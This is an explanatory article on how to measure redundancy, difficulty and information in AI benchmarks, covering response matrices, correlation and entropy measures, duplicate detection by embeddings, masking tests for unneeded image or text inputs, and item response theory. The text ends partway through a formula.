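# Measuring how much information an AI benchmark contains: redundancy, difficulty and breadth

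## What a benchmark score is made of and what "information" means here

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key. Developers and researchers run AI models on it and compare the results, usually by the percentage each model got right. MMLU, a long-standing test of general knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, but a score based on that many answers can be much less precise than the number suggests. Some questions may be near-copies of others, and some may be so easy or so badly worded that every model gets the same result. A benchmark may also rank models just as another benchmark already ranked them, so that running it adds little information. Researchers have proposed measures for each of these problems, mostly by borrowing from statistics, information theory and the design of exams for people.

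The problem has grown with the amount of testing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 language benchmarks in the release report for Qwen3.5 and 43 benchmarks in the one for Kimi K2.5, and developers run the same tests many more times while they are building a model. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, which means that the best models score so close together near the top of the range that the test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was still 42.9%. They note that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and the models really have mastered the task. Some developers have stopped reporting the older tests. According to *Benchmark-Based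 Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), no scores are reported for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although a developer may also drop a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

### A response matrix with six items

A response matrix records which benchmark items each model answered correctly. An item is one question or task, with its answer key and any image or other material. If five models take a six-item benchmark, the matrix has five rows, one for each model, and six columns, one for each item. Each cell is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

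| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 (83%) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/6 (67%) |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/6 (67%) |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 (50%) |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 (17%) |

The last column is the ordinary benchmark score, the mean of the row. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes this mean as only one way to score a benchmark. Scoring requires choosing which items to use, how to mark each answer and how to combine the marks. The ordinary score uses every item, marks each answer right or wrong, and averages the marks.

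Model A leads, B and C tie, D follows and E comes last. Deleting items 1, 2 and 4, half the benchmark, leaves this ranking unchanged, including the tie. Every model solved item 1 and none solved item 2, so neither can affect the order, and item 4 has exactly the same column as item 3. On the remaining three items, the models score 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0.

The percentages do change. A rises to 100% and E falls to zero. D's lead over E used to be twice A's lead over B, because items 3 and 4 both counted. Now the two leads are equal. The duplicate column had given one distinction double weight. Whole benchmarks can have the same effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to average benchmark scores, and acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight without changing any questions.

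We can also count the pairs of models that an item separates. If *k* out of *n* models solve it, it separates *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs. Of the ten pairs in the table, items 5 and 6 separate six each, items 3 and 4 separate the same four, and items 1 and 2 separate none. Real benchmarks have many items that separate no pairs. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to the small Gemma 3 4B, on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models got the same result on 148 of the questions (36.5%).

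### Correlation and R²

Saying that two sets of results "agree" requires a number, and three are in common use.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores, *a* and *b*, follow a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²]

Here *ā* and *b̄* are the means of the lists. The value runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. R² measures how good predictions are. It equals 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SST is the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their mean. Perfect predictions give 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative number.

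The toy benchmark shows how much these measures can differ. The full scores are 5, 4, 4, 3, 1 and the shortened ones are 3, 2, 2, 1, 0. The Spearman correlation is exactly 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.98. A straight line fitted to predict the full score from the short one has an R² of 0.97, the square of the Pearson correlation. Using the short test's percentage directly as an estimate of the full percentage lowers R² to 0.67, because the estimate is too high for A and too low for D and E. The three items therefore preserve the order given by all six, but estimate the raw percentages rather poorly.

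Correlations can also show how much scores depend on the marking method. Pall marked the same answers twice, once by strict matching against a reference text and once with another language model as judge. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.27, which for twelve models is indistinguishable from no correlation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching, yet the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that strict matching had rejected. The ones and zeros in a response matrix therefore depend partly on the marking rule, and so does every measure computed from them.

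### Three kinds of redundancy

"Redundant" sounds like a single fault, but it covers at least three.

- **Content redundancy**: items repeat one another's images or wording. One can judge this from the items themselves, without running a model.
- **Input redundancy**: part of an item is unnecessary for answering it. A photograph of a banana adds nothing to the question of what colour ripe bananas are.
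- **Response redundancy**: the results on some items or benchmarks make the results on others predictable. Items 3 and 4 in the table have it.

None of these implies the others. Items 3 and 4 have matching columns even though one might be about algebra and the other about French history. Two questions about the same photograph can require different skills and split the models differently. An item with a useless image may still separate models very well, but on general knowledge rather than vision.

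The literature uses terms such as "redundancy" inconsistently, which makes its figures easy to misread. Two 2025 papers on tests for models that read images as well as text define it differently. *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks* (Li, Li and colleagues) uses "redundancy" to mean unneeded input, and calls repeated samples a lack of "diversity". *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) uses "redundancy" to mean agreement between model rankings, because it assumes that models will finish in a similar order on two tests that draw on similar abilities. It describes redundant items as ones that closely resemble each other, but it computes how well a random subset of items reproduces the full ranking, and a subset can do that without any two items being alike. A benchmark could therefore do badly on one paper's measure of redundancy and well on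 the other's.

"Information density" also has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues use it for an overall quality that depends on faulty items, difficulty, redundancy and diversity. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses it for the number of effectively independent directions in a set of benchmark scores, divided by the number of benchmarks.

### Three meanings of information

**Entropy** measures how uncertain an outcome is before it is observed. If a share *p* of models solve an item, the entropy of its result is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. An item that half the models solve has one bit, the maximum. Items 1 and 2 in the table have zero bits because their results were certain in advance. Item 3 has 0.72 bits and item 5 has 0.97.

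Entropy also gives a measure of overlap. The mutual information of two items is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair. For items 3 and 4 it is 0.72 bits, the full entropy of each item, because knowing one result determines the other. For items 5 and 6 it is about 0.02 bits. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, however. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, define the redundancy of a set of items as the average mutual information between its pairs, which makes it response redundancy measured item by item. Li and colleagues also start from entropy. They argue that correct answers used to be surprising, but today's models usually succeed, so most of the information is now in their mistakes. They build their combined formula from this idea.

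**Fisher information** is how much an item narrows the estimate of a model's ability, at a given level of ability. It comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the properties of items together. An item's Fisher information isn't fixed, because it depends on the ability of the model being tested. A university physics question helps to estimate the ability of a strong model but is almost no help with a weak one, which would fail it anyway. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run with 50 checkpoints on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the items with the most Fisher information were very easy ones at the start of the run and very difficult ones at the end.

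**Explained variance** is how well a benchmark's scores predict other scores, usually measured by R². If coding scores predict mathematics scores closely, the mathematics test adds little new variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table of public scores, as of May 2026, for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two underlying factors accounted for over 90% of the variation among models, but the blocks were small, and the widest covered 13 benchmarks and only six models. The researchers caution that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be useful, because running it can show where a model fails or whether it may have seen the questions before.

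High information in one of these senses doesn't imply high information in the others. If an item has a broken answer key and models get it right half the time by luck, its entropy is one bit, the maximum, but its Fisher information is close to zero because a stronger model is no more likely to succeed. No other result predicts the item, so someone who analyzed explained variance carelessly would count it as independent signal. Low redundancy is therefore not a virtue on its own. Fifty excellent items on one skill, by contrast, can each have high Fisher information for models of the right level, yet together they have a great deal of response redundancy because they all rank the models in much the same way.

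### Why every result belongs to a benchmark and a model population

The set of models whose results go into a measure is its model population, and changing it can change the answer. If a sixth model, F, is added to the table and solves only items 1, 5 and 6, it gets 3 out of 6 on the full benchmark, level with D. On the shortened benchmark it gets 2 out of 3, level with B and C and ahead of D. The deletion was harmless for the original five models, but it changes the ranking once F is included. If the added model instead solves every item, then item 2, which previously separated no models, becomes the only item that separates the new model from A.

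Difficulty works the same way, since it is how often a stated population fails an item (or the item's place on a scale fitted to that population's results). *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports results for 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 MMLU items, and for 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a successor designed to be harder. A substantial share of the MMLU-Pro items were very easy for the newer models. The two sets of figures come from different models, and the paper warns that they are not comparable, so this result does not show that MMLU-Pro is the easier test.

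Response redundancy can change sign from one population of models to another. Sha and Zhao looked at the correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, on a public leaderboard of openly available models. It was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. An analyst who saw only the larger population would conclude that the tests partly duplicate each other, while one who saw only the smaller would conclude that progress on one comes at the expense of the other. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the mix of model sizes. Size can hardly explain all of it, because after they adjusted for it the correlation was still +0.32 in the larger population (among the 3,502 models of known size) and −0.63 in the smaller. How the 188 models were selected or trained must also matter. Sha and Zhao conclude that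 such a measure describes how a benchmark interacts with a population, and that analysts should recompute it as models change. Zhang and colleagues likewise found more overlap among the 50 weakest models in their data than among the 50 strongest.

Still, the figures are not arbitrary. In a pool of 122 models on the same MMLU-Pro items, resampling the models or leaving out one developer at a time changed the difficulty estimates only a little. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU items from 1,000 open models, and then from two random halves of 500. The estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.992. Both halves came from the same leaderboard, so the correlation shows that the estimates are precise for that population, but not whether the same items would be hard for the newest models. The 1,000 entries also included only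 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. Paquin and Jain consider this harmless for estimating item difficulty, but it inflates any statistic that counts each entry as a separate model.

Difficulty might also be estimated from the item itself, without testing a population of models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) moves towards this by defining what an item demands without reference to how a fixed population performs on it. Demands defined this way could stay the same as models improve. Predicting actual failure rates from the text is harder. When Paquin and Jain fed the wording and answer options of MMLU items to a small language encoder, its predictions of difficulty reached an R² of only 0.127 on held-out items. A better encoder might do more, but for now a difficulty figure is hard to interpret without knowing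 which models were tested and when.

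## Finding repeated images and questions

Developers can look for content redundancy before running any models, and the effort is worthwhile because copies can change which model wins.

Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 100 items are distinct questions and the other 20 are copies of one additional question. Model A answers 50 of the 80 correctly but fails the repeated question, so it scores 50. Model B answers only 35 of the 80 correctly but gets the repeated question right, which adds 20 points and brings its score to 55.

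| Model | Distinct questions solved | Copied question | Score with copies | Score after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 80 | fails | 50/100 (50%) | 50/81 (62%) |
| B | 35 of 80 | passes | 55/100 (55%) | 36/81 (44%) |

B leads by five percentage points with the copies in place, but A leads by 17 once they are merged into one item. Copies also make a score less precise than it would be with the same number of distinct items. The calculation of this loss is in a later section.

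Merging copies that got in by accident is surely right, but it changes what the benchmark measures. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shrinking benchmarks, distinguishes compression from repair. Compression is meant to reproduce the original result with fewer items. Repair involves checking whether the original result was the right target, and a repaired benchmark needs to be validated as a new one. In the example, B would still lead after a faithful compression, but A leads after a repair.

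### From items to a surviving share

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing text or pixels. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. Li and colleagues apply the usual procedure to images and questions separately. It has four steps.

1. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each image or question into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar content gets similar lists.
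2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters, placing the cluster centres so that items lie close to them.
3. Within each cluster, a program computes the cosine similarity of every pair, **e**ᵢ·**e**ⱼ / (‖**e**ᵢ‖ ‖**e**ⱼ‖), which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It puts the items with the highest average similarity first.
4. The program then goes down the list and drops any item whose similarity to one it has already kept exceeds a threshold, τ.

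The result is the number of items kept divided by the number at the start.

The order of the list can change the share of questions kept. Suppose question 2 is close to both question 1 and question 3, but 1 and 3 are not close to each other. A program that starts with question 2 drops the other two and keeps one third of the questions, while one that starts with question 1 drops only question 2 and keeps two thirds. Sorting the most typical items first, as in step 3, tends to give the lower share.

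Li and colleagues combine the two shares into one diversity score:

*D*_div = (*w*_img · *s*_img + *w*_txt · *s*_txt) / (*w*_img + *w*_txt)

Here *s*_img and *s*_txt are the surviving shares of images and questions. The weights are the number of tokens (units of model input) in each part. Every image counts as 167 tokens, while the average question has between 19 and 56, depending on the benchmark. For A-Bench, a test about AI-generated pictures that averages 28.47 tokens per question, the score is (167 × 0.999 + 28.47 × 0.601) / 195.47 = 0.941.

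The researchers computed this for 19 benchmarks released between June 2022 and October 2024, using random samples of up to 1,000 items from each. The encoder was CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions. Some of the results:

| Benchmark | Image share | Text share | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Bench | 0.987 | 0.640 | 0.951 |
| A-Bench | 0.999 | 0.601 | 0.941 |
| MME | 0.950 | 0.113 | 0.842 |
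| RealWorldQA | 0.749 | 0.796 | 0.756 |
| POPE | 0.432 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| HR-Bench | 0.155 | 0.446 | 0.205 |
| HallusionBench | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.191 |

HR-Bench and HallusionBench score low because they often have several questions about the same picture and because each has a fairly uniform visual style, with landscapes in HR-Bench and screen content in HallusionBench. Only about one image remains for every six items after filtering. POPE scores low mostly because its questions follow a yes-or-no template with a small vocabulary. Its text share of 0.001 would correspond to one question remaining out of 1,000 sampled.

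POPE still effectively contains more than one question, because each item is an image together with a question, and the formula doesn't account for the combination. If a benchmark asks whether each of two photographs shows a dog and whether it shows a car, no item repeats, yet both shares are 50%, and so is the diversity score. A benchmark that contained every item twice would also score 50%. The score therefore can't distinguish a reused template or picture from a duplicated item, so finding duplicates requires comparing the image and question jointly.

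A second problem is that the text share gets only 10% to 25% of the weight, because images use so many more tokens. MME uses the same kind of template as POPE, and the filter removes almost nine in ten of its questions, but it still scores 0.842. With equal weights it would score 0.53. Token counts measure the size of a model's input, and there is no obvious reason to use them to measure how much repetition matters. The two shares are more informative separately than averaged.

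Li and colleagues also tried proxies that take less compute because they need no encoder. For images, they measured how much brightness, contrast, colour, blur and texture vary across the benchmark. For text, they sorted questions into ten types, mostly by first word (such as "what", "how" or "is"), and calculated the proportion of each type. They then fitted small random forests (sets of simple decision trees) to predict the image and text shares from these features. Ten question types are a lot of predictors for 19 benchmarks, so the predictions may be less accurate on a new benchmark.

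To check both methods, five PhD candidates rated the image and text diversity of each benchmark from 0 to 5. Agreement with their ratings, measured as the average of the Spearman and Pearson correlations, was above 0.7 for both methods. It was about 0.9 for images and lowest for text. The ratings confirm that the measure captures how repetitive a benchmark looks to people, but the raters did not judge whether models respond to similar items in the same way.

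Li and colleagues warn that a low score does not necessarily mean a benchmark is poor. A benchmark for self-driving cars, for example, will contain many similar street scenes. They also say the measure is not meant for benchmarks such as OCR-Bench, whose images are all documents.

### Repeated questions in text benchmarks

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) was an early application to well-known text benchmarks. Its method removes easy items, items that models have probably seen in training, and items that resemble each other. To find similar items, the researchers embedded each question with its answer options and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings. They set the threshold at the first peak in the distribution of distances, so that it would adapt to each dataset. They then grouped the pairs below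 the threshold into clusters and deleted a random half of each cluster.

Exact duplicates were rare, at 1.2% of MMLU, 0.2% of ARC (a set of science questions) and none of CommonsenseQA. The similarity filter caught more, with 12.6% of ARC, 8.9% of CommonsenseQA and either 3.3% or 4.6% of MMLU (the paper's table and text disagree). The researchers read 100 of the removed items and judged 93 similar, five borderline and two not similar. This is good precision, but they checked only removed items, so the result can't show how many near-copies the filter missed.

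The complete method removed 43% of MMLU and left the ranking of 29 models of the time almost unchanged, with a Kendall's τ of 0.978. (Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order.) Most of the deleted items were easy ones, so this result should not be credited to the similarity filter.

Repetition is more common when models write the questions. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write 35 questions each and kept all 420 unedited. One of the researchers read them all and merged those with the same task and answer, which left 346 distinct tasks, or 82%. Six models independently produced the same classic puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia. Repeats made up 38% of the reasoning questions but only 2% of the creative ones.

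### Choosing the threshold

The surviving share depends on τ, which has no natural value. Li and colleagues do not state the value they used, so their shares are hard to reproduce exactly. A moderate change in τ would change the shares but probably not how the benchmarks compare.

Margalit and colleagues show how much the number of repeats found depends on the similarity threshold. They compared their 420 questions with MMLU and counted those whose closest match reached a given cosine similarity. They found 18 at a threshold of 0.70, six at 0.80, one at 0.85 and none at 0.90. No threshold separated the real repeats from the rest. A question about the largest planet had a similarity of 0.829 to one about the largest moon, though the answers differ. Two questions on the cause of the seasons had a similarity of only 0.806, so any threshold low enough to match them would also match the planet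 and moon questions.

Matching questions by wording also produces false matches. One generated question was about who won the 2024 US presidential election. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, includes a question about who won the 2032 election, to which the right response is that nobody can know yet. The two questions differ by little more than a digit but test opposite things. In an early version of the screen, a string-matching function that ignored unmatched words paired a number-sequence puzzle with "8 + 8 ÷ 2 + 2 =". That function alone raised the number of apparent MMLU duplicates from one to 17.

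A developer can choose between similarity measures by testing them on cases with known answers. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) includes a small test set for this, RedundantQA. Each reference question comes with two paraphrases that test the same knowledge and two lookalikes that share its wording but test something else. A good measure should rank the paraphrases closer to the reference question than the lookalikes. A developer could also build a similar set from their own benchmark and pick the similarity threshold that gives the fewest errors on it, which seems better than reusing a threshold from another dataset.

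The threshold matters much less when the copies are nearly exact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, looked for test samples that also appear in training data. Such overlap lets a model recall answers, which is a different problem from repeats inside a test set giving one question extra weight. They first counted only samples with identical pixels and captions, and found overlaps of up to 68.4% of a test set. When they relaxed the rule to an image similarity of 0.97 and nearly identical captions, the large overlaps rose by less than one percentage point.

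### Similar questions can get different results

All these methods assume that items with similar content give similar information about models. This assumption is the weakest part of the approach, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The most direct test is in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* by Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026). They used four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and Omni-MATH) and published results for 66 models. They drew a graph in which each question is a point and a line joins any two questions with close embeddings, then looked for the largest set of questions with no lines between them. In the earlier example of three questions, that set is questions 1 and 3, whatever order the questions are listed in.

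The thresholds were percentiles of the distances between questions. Treating the closest 10% or 20% of pairs as redundant removed 64% to 82% of the questions, and the Spearman correlation with the full ranking stayed at 0.97 to 0.98. At thresholds of 80% to 95%, the correlation fell to between 0.67 and 0.81.

Random subsets of the same size preserved the ranking just as well, and on average slightly better, so the first result is not strong support for removing similar questions. The ranking held up because a few hundred questions are enough to rank 66 models of widely different ability. Even the mildest threshold, the closest 10% of pairs, was far looser than the word "redundant" suggests. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has 499,500 pairs, so this threshold gives each question an average of about 100 supposed duplicates. A percentile rule will find such pairs in any benchmark, however varied,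 because there is always a closest 10%.

Kjorvezir and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring questions behave alike, and found that close pairs tended to share a subject and difficulty but were not interchangeable. The filter reliably changed the mix of subjects. In MMLU-Pro, mathematics fell from 12.5% of the questions to 6.4%, and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. That may be an improvement if the original mix was accidental, but the filter reweighted the subjects rather than removing repeats.

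The link between similar questions and similar rankings is also loose for whole tasks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared 23 cybersecurity tasks, which form 253 pairs, on ten models. Pairs with more similar questions tended to rank the models more similarly, but the correlation was only 0.516. Ten models give noisy rankings, which may hide part of the relationship. Still, the clearest reversals, where two tasks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders, came from tasks with similar content but different evaluation conventions. Many tasks with dissimilar questions also ranked the models in much the same way, so repeated content was not the main reason for those similar rankings.

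A sensible filter might therefore use both kinds of evidence. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines text redundancy as the similarity of two items' embeddings, and ranking redundancy as the correlation between their columns in the response matrix. Its filter goes through the items in order and drops one if *either* figure is too high when compared with an earlier item. This is efficient if the only aim is to reproduce the total score. But it deletes too much to be a good search for duplicates, because it removes similar questions that separate models differently and unrelated questions that happen to have the same column. With five models marked right or wrong, there are only 32 possible columns, so any benchmark with more than 32 items must contain a matching pair.

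Requiring *both* figures to be high would be safer. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *MetaEval* that items with redundant content can still draw different responses from strong and weak models, so pruning on content alone may throw away some of the most useful items. Requiring both would also meet this objection, but the filter would then need results from a population of models.

### Comparing features inside a model

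Text embeddings can also miss questions that look different but require the same work. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen models, gives an example from two mathematics benchmarks. One problem is to find what percentage of someone's spools of thread are blue, and the other is to find what percentage of someone's socks are red. Both are solved by adding up the items, dividing, and expressing the ratio as a percentage.

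The Qwen team's alternative is to compare what happens inside a model as it reads each question. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a topic or a type of operation. If many questions activate the same features, the benchmark is redundant by this measure. The formula is

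*R̂* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c_N*) / *F*

where *N* is the number of items, *F* is the number of distinct features that the whole benchmark activates, and *cₙ* is the average share of those features that a random set of *n* items activates.

For example, suppose a benchmark has three items with two active features each. If no features overlap, *F* is 6, and one, two and three items cover 1/3, 2/3 and all of the features. These shares sum to 2, so *R̂* = 2/6 = 0.33. If the first two items activate the same pair of features, *F* is 4. One item then covers half of the features and two items cover 5/6 on average, so *R̂* rises to 0.58. If all three items activate the same pair, *F* is 2 and *R̂* is 1.5.

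The team compared this feature measure with response redundancy, which is how closely random subsets of a benchmark reproduce its full ranking of models, averaged over every subset size. They used 17 benchmarks and 26 pre-training checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) that differed in the amount and mix of training data. The Spearman correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. Computing the feature measure takes one model and no answers, so it is promising for developers who want to know how far a new test could shrink.

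Some of the correlation could come from benchmark size alone. Both measures tend to rise with size, because 200 items are a small part of a large test and may already rank the models well. The team points out that GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and that SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. Those cases show that size isn't the only factor, but a correlation adjusted for size would be more convincing. The result might also be weaker for finished models from competing developers, which differ from one another much more than training checkpoints do.

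The correlation is between whole benchmarks. It suggests that a test with repetitive features can usually lose many items without changing the ranking, but it does not show that any two particular items with the same features are interchangeable, which someone would need to know before deleting one as a duplicate.

### Repeats that are there on purpose

Some benchmarks repeat questions deliberately. A developer may reword a question several times to see whether a model's answer stays the same, or change one detail to see whether the answer changes when it should. A similarity filter would delete the variants that these tests need. *Qwen-Scope* also notes that redundancy can be desirable because repeated measurement reduces the variance of a score.

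Scoring the variants as a group keeps them all without giving one question extra weight. Suppose the 20 copies in the opening example had been rewordings, and model B had answered 14 of them correctly. Counting each one separately would add 14 points to B's total, averaging them into one item would add 0.7, and requiring all 20 to be right would add nothing. Averaging suits a test of knowledge and the strict rule a test of consistency. Li and colleagues use the strict rule elsewhere in their work, running each question with five random seeds and counting it as correct only if all five answers match the key.

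Grouping requires a record of which items belong together, and the benchmark's developer can best supply it. If the data files label each family of variants, nobody has to guess from embeddings whether two questions are similar by accident or were deliberately written as variants.

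## Questions whose results mislead: unneeded inputs and faulty answer keys

Two faults in a benchmark question can give a misleading picture of a model's ability, and a search for duplicates will find neither. A model may answer a question about a photograph correctly without using the photograph, or it may give the right answer but be marked wrong because the answer key has an error. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so a benchmark with both can have a reasonable-looking average even when many of the individual results are misleading.

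### Hiding the image or the question

Researchers usually check for unneeded inputs with a masking test. They run a model on the complete items, then without the image, and then with the image but without the question text. The answer options stay visible throughout. If accuracy hardly drops without the image, most of the items did not need it.

Li and colleagues combine the two masked runs into one redundancy score, where lower is better:

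*D*_red = (*w*_img · Acc_no image + *w*_txt · Acc_no text) / (*w*_img + *w*_txt)

The weights are the same token counts as in the diversity score, so the run without images accounts for most of the score. On MMStar, a 2024 benchmark whose questions average 40.25 tokens, the model got 5.6% right without the image and 4.5% without the question. The score is (167 × 0.056 + 40.25 × 0.045) / 207.25 = 0.054.

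These accuracies are low because, under the strict rule described earlier, all five runs of an item must match the key. A model that guessed independently among four options on each run would pass an item about once in 1,024 attempts. All the masked results come from one model, QwenVL-2.5, because most of the others refused to answer when an input was missing.

| Benchmark | Average number of options | Correct without image | Correct without question | Redundancy score |
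|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 2 | 0.634 | not measured | 0.562 |
| HallusionBench | 2 | 0.362 | not measured | 0.312 |
| A-OKVQA | 4 | 0.262 | 0.104 | 0.243 |
| MME | 2 | 0.153 | not measured | 0.133 |
| MMStar | 3.8 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| MME-RealWorld | 5 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.040 |

The five PhD candidates who rated diversity also judged whether each item still had enough information after one input was removed. Their judgments correlated with the model's results at about 0.85 across benchmarks.

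### Why the chance level matters

POPE looks by far the worst in the table, but its questions have only two answers, yes and no. If half the keys are "no", a model that cannot see the image and always answers "no" will be right on those items in all five runs and score 50%. The five-run rule filters out nearly all random guessing, which would pass only 3% of two-option items, but it can't filter out a habit of always answering "no". POPE's 63.4% could therefore be 60 points above chance or only 13, depending on how the model guesses.

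MME has the same yes-or-no format, yet QwenVL-2.5 got only 15.3% of it right without images. Some of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from how consistently the model guesses without images, rather than from the questions themselves.

The combined score for two-option benchmarks also has an arithmetic problem. Li and colleagues do not test these benchmarks with the question hidden, since choosing between "yes" and "no" without a question is meaningless. But their published scores fit the formula only if the missing accuracy from that test counts as zero. POPE's published score is 0.562, which equals 0.634 × 167 / 188.53. Leaving out the text term would give 0.634.

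Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, measured the chance level directly on 23 benchmarks. To hide an image or a question, they replaced it with one from another item, because a blank image or an empty question is unlike anything a model normally receives and may cause odd behaviour. They ran each benchmark with the correct pair, with only the image correct, with only the question correct, and with both replaced. The last run gives the chance level. Their main results use the majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

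POPE was one of the best benchmarks on this test. It was one of only four, along with MME, COCO and V*, where accuracy was close to the random baseline when either input was wrong. POPE and MME ask questions with opposite answers about the same images, so a model that relies on only one input will get one question right and the other wrong. I trust this result more than POPE's score of 0.562 because this result comes with a measured baseline.

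Lucky guesses can also make developers delete good items when they clean up a test. Li and colleagues advise developers to run a masking test before release and delete the items that a model still answers correctly. On 1,000 sound four-option items, they would delete about 250 because of lucky guesses after a single run without images. The five-run rule would cut this to about one if the guesses were independent. But if the items were 1,000 balanced yes-or-no questions and the model always gave the same answer, developers would delete about 500 even under the five-run rule.

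### What a correct answer without the image means

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MMEVALPRO*, give three reasons a model may score above chance without the image: the text may be sufficient, the model may have seen the item in training, or it may have guessed from the wording and the options. Only the first means the image was unnecessary. They found this to be the case for 43.08% of ScienceQA items, 5.37% of MathVista items and 2.97% of items in MMMU, a test of university-level problems. Yet GPT-4o scored 46.09% on their MMMU items without images, against 54.85% with them, so most of its success without images must have come from memory or guessing.

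To fix this, they added two questions to each original item, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed to solve the problem. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. On MMMU, this cut GPT-4o's score without images from 46.09% to 8.71%, and its score with images from 54.85% to 25.08%. The rule makes lucky answers much rarer, but part of the wider gap between the two scores comes from the rule itself, because a model without the image will usually fail the added perception question even when the original item could be answered from text alone.

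A question can be unnecessary too. If the options are four objects and only one of them is in the picture, a model can choose it without seeing the question. Madaan and colleagues found that models given only the right image beat the random baseline by 41% on MMBench. They argue that many newer benchmarks replaced shortcuts through the text with shortcuts through the image. Li and colleagues got only 12.6% on the first version of MMBench without the question. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a different model, removed the text rather than replacing it, and required five correct runs.

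Redundancy as measured by masking can also increase as models improve, even if the benchmark's items stay the same. On MMMU and MMBench, Madaan and colleagues found that larger models did better with the complete items and also relied more on single inputs. Redundancy can also vary within a benchmark. On COCO, models given only the question scored barely above chance overall but did well on questions about the relative location of objects.

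### Estimating which items need both inputs

Overall accuracy on a benchmark with masked inputs does not show which items are at fault, and one model's answer to one item may be luck. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues therefore combine the answers of many models in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method, M3IRT, extends item response theory. Every model answers every item in four conditions: with both image and text, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither.

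The method splits both ability (*θ*) and difficulty (*b*) into four parts:

ability = *θ*_base + *s*_img *θ*_img + *s*_txt *θ*_txt + *s*_img *s*_txt *θ*_cross

difficulty = *b*_base − *s*_img *b*_img − *s*_txt *b*_txt − *s*_img *s*_txt *b*_cross

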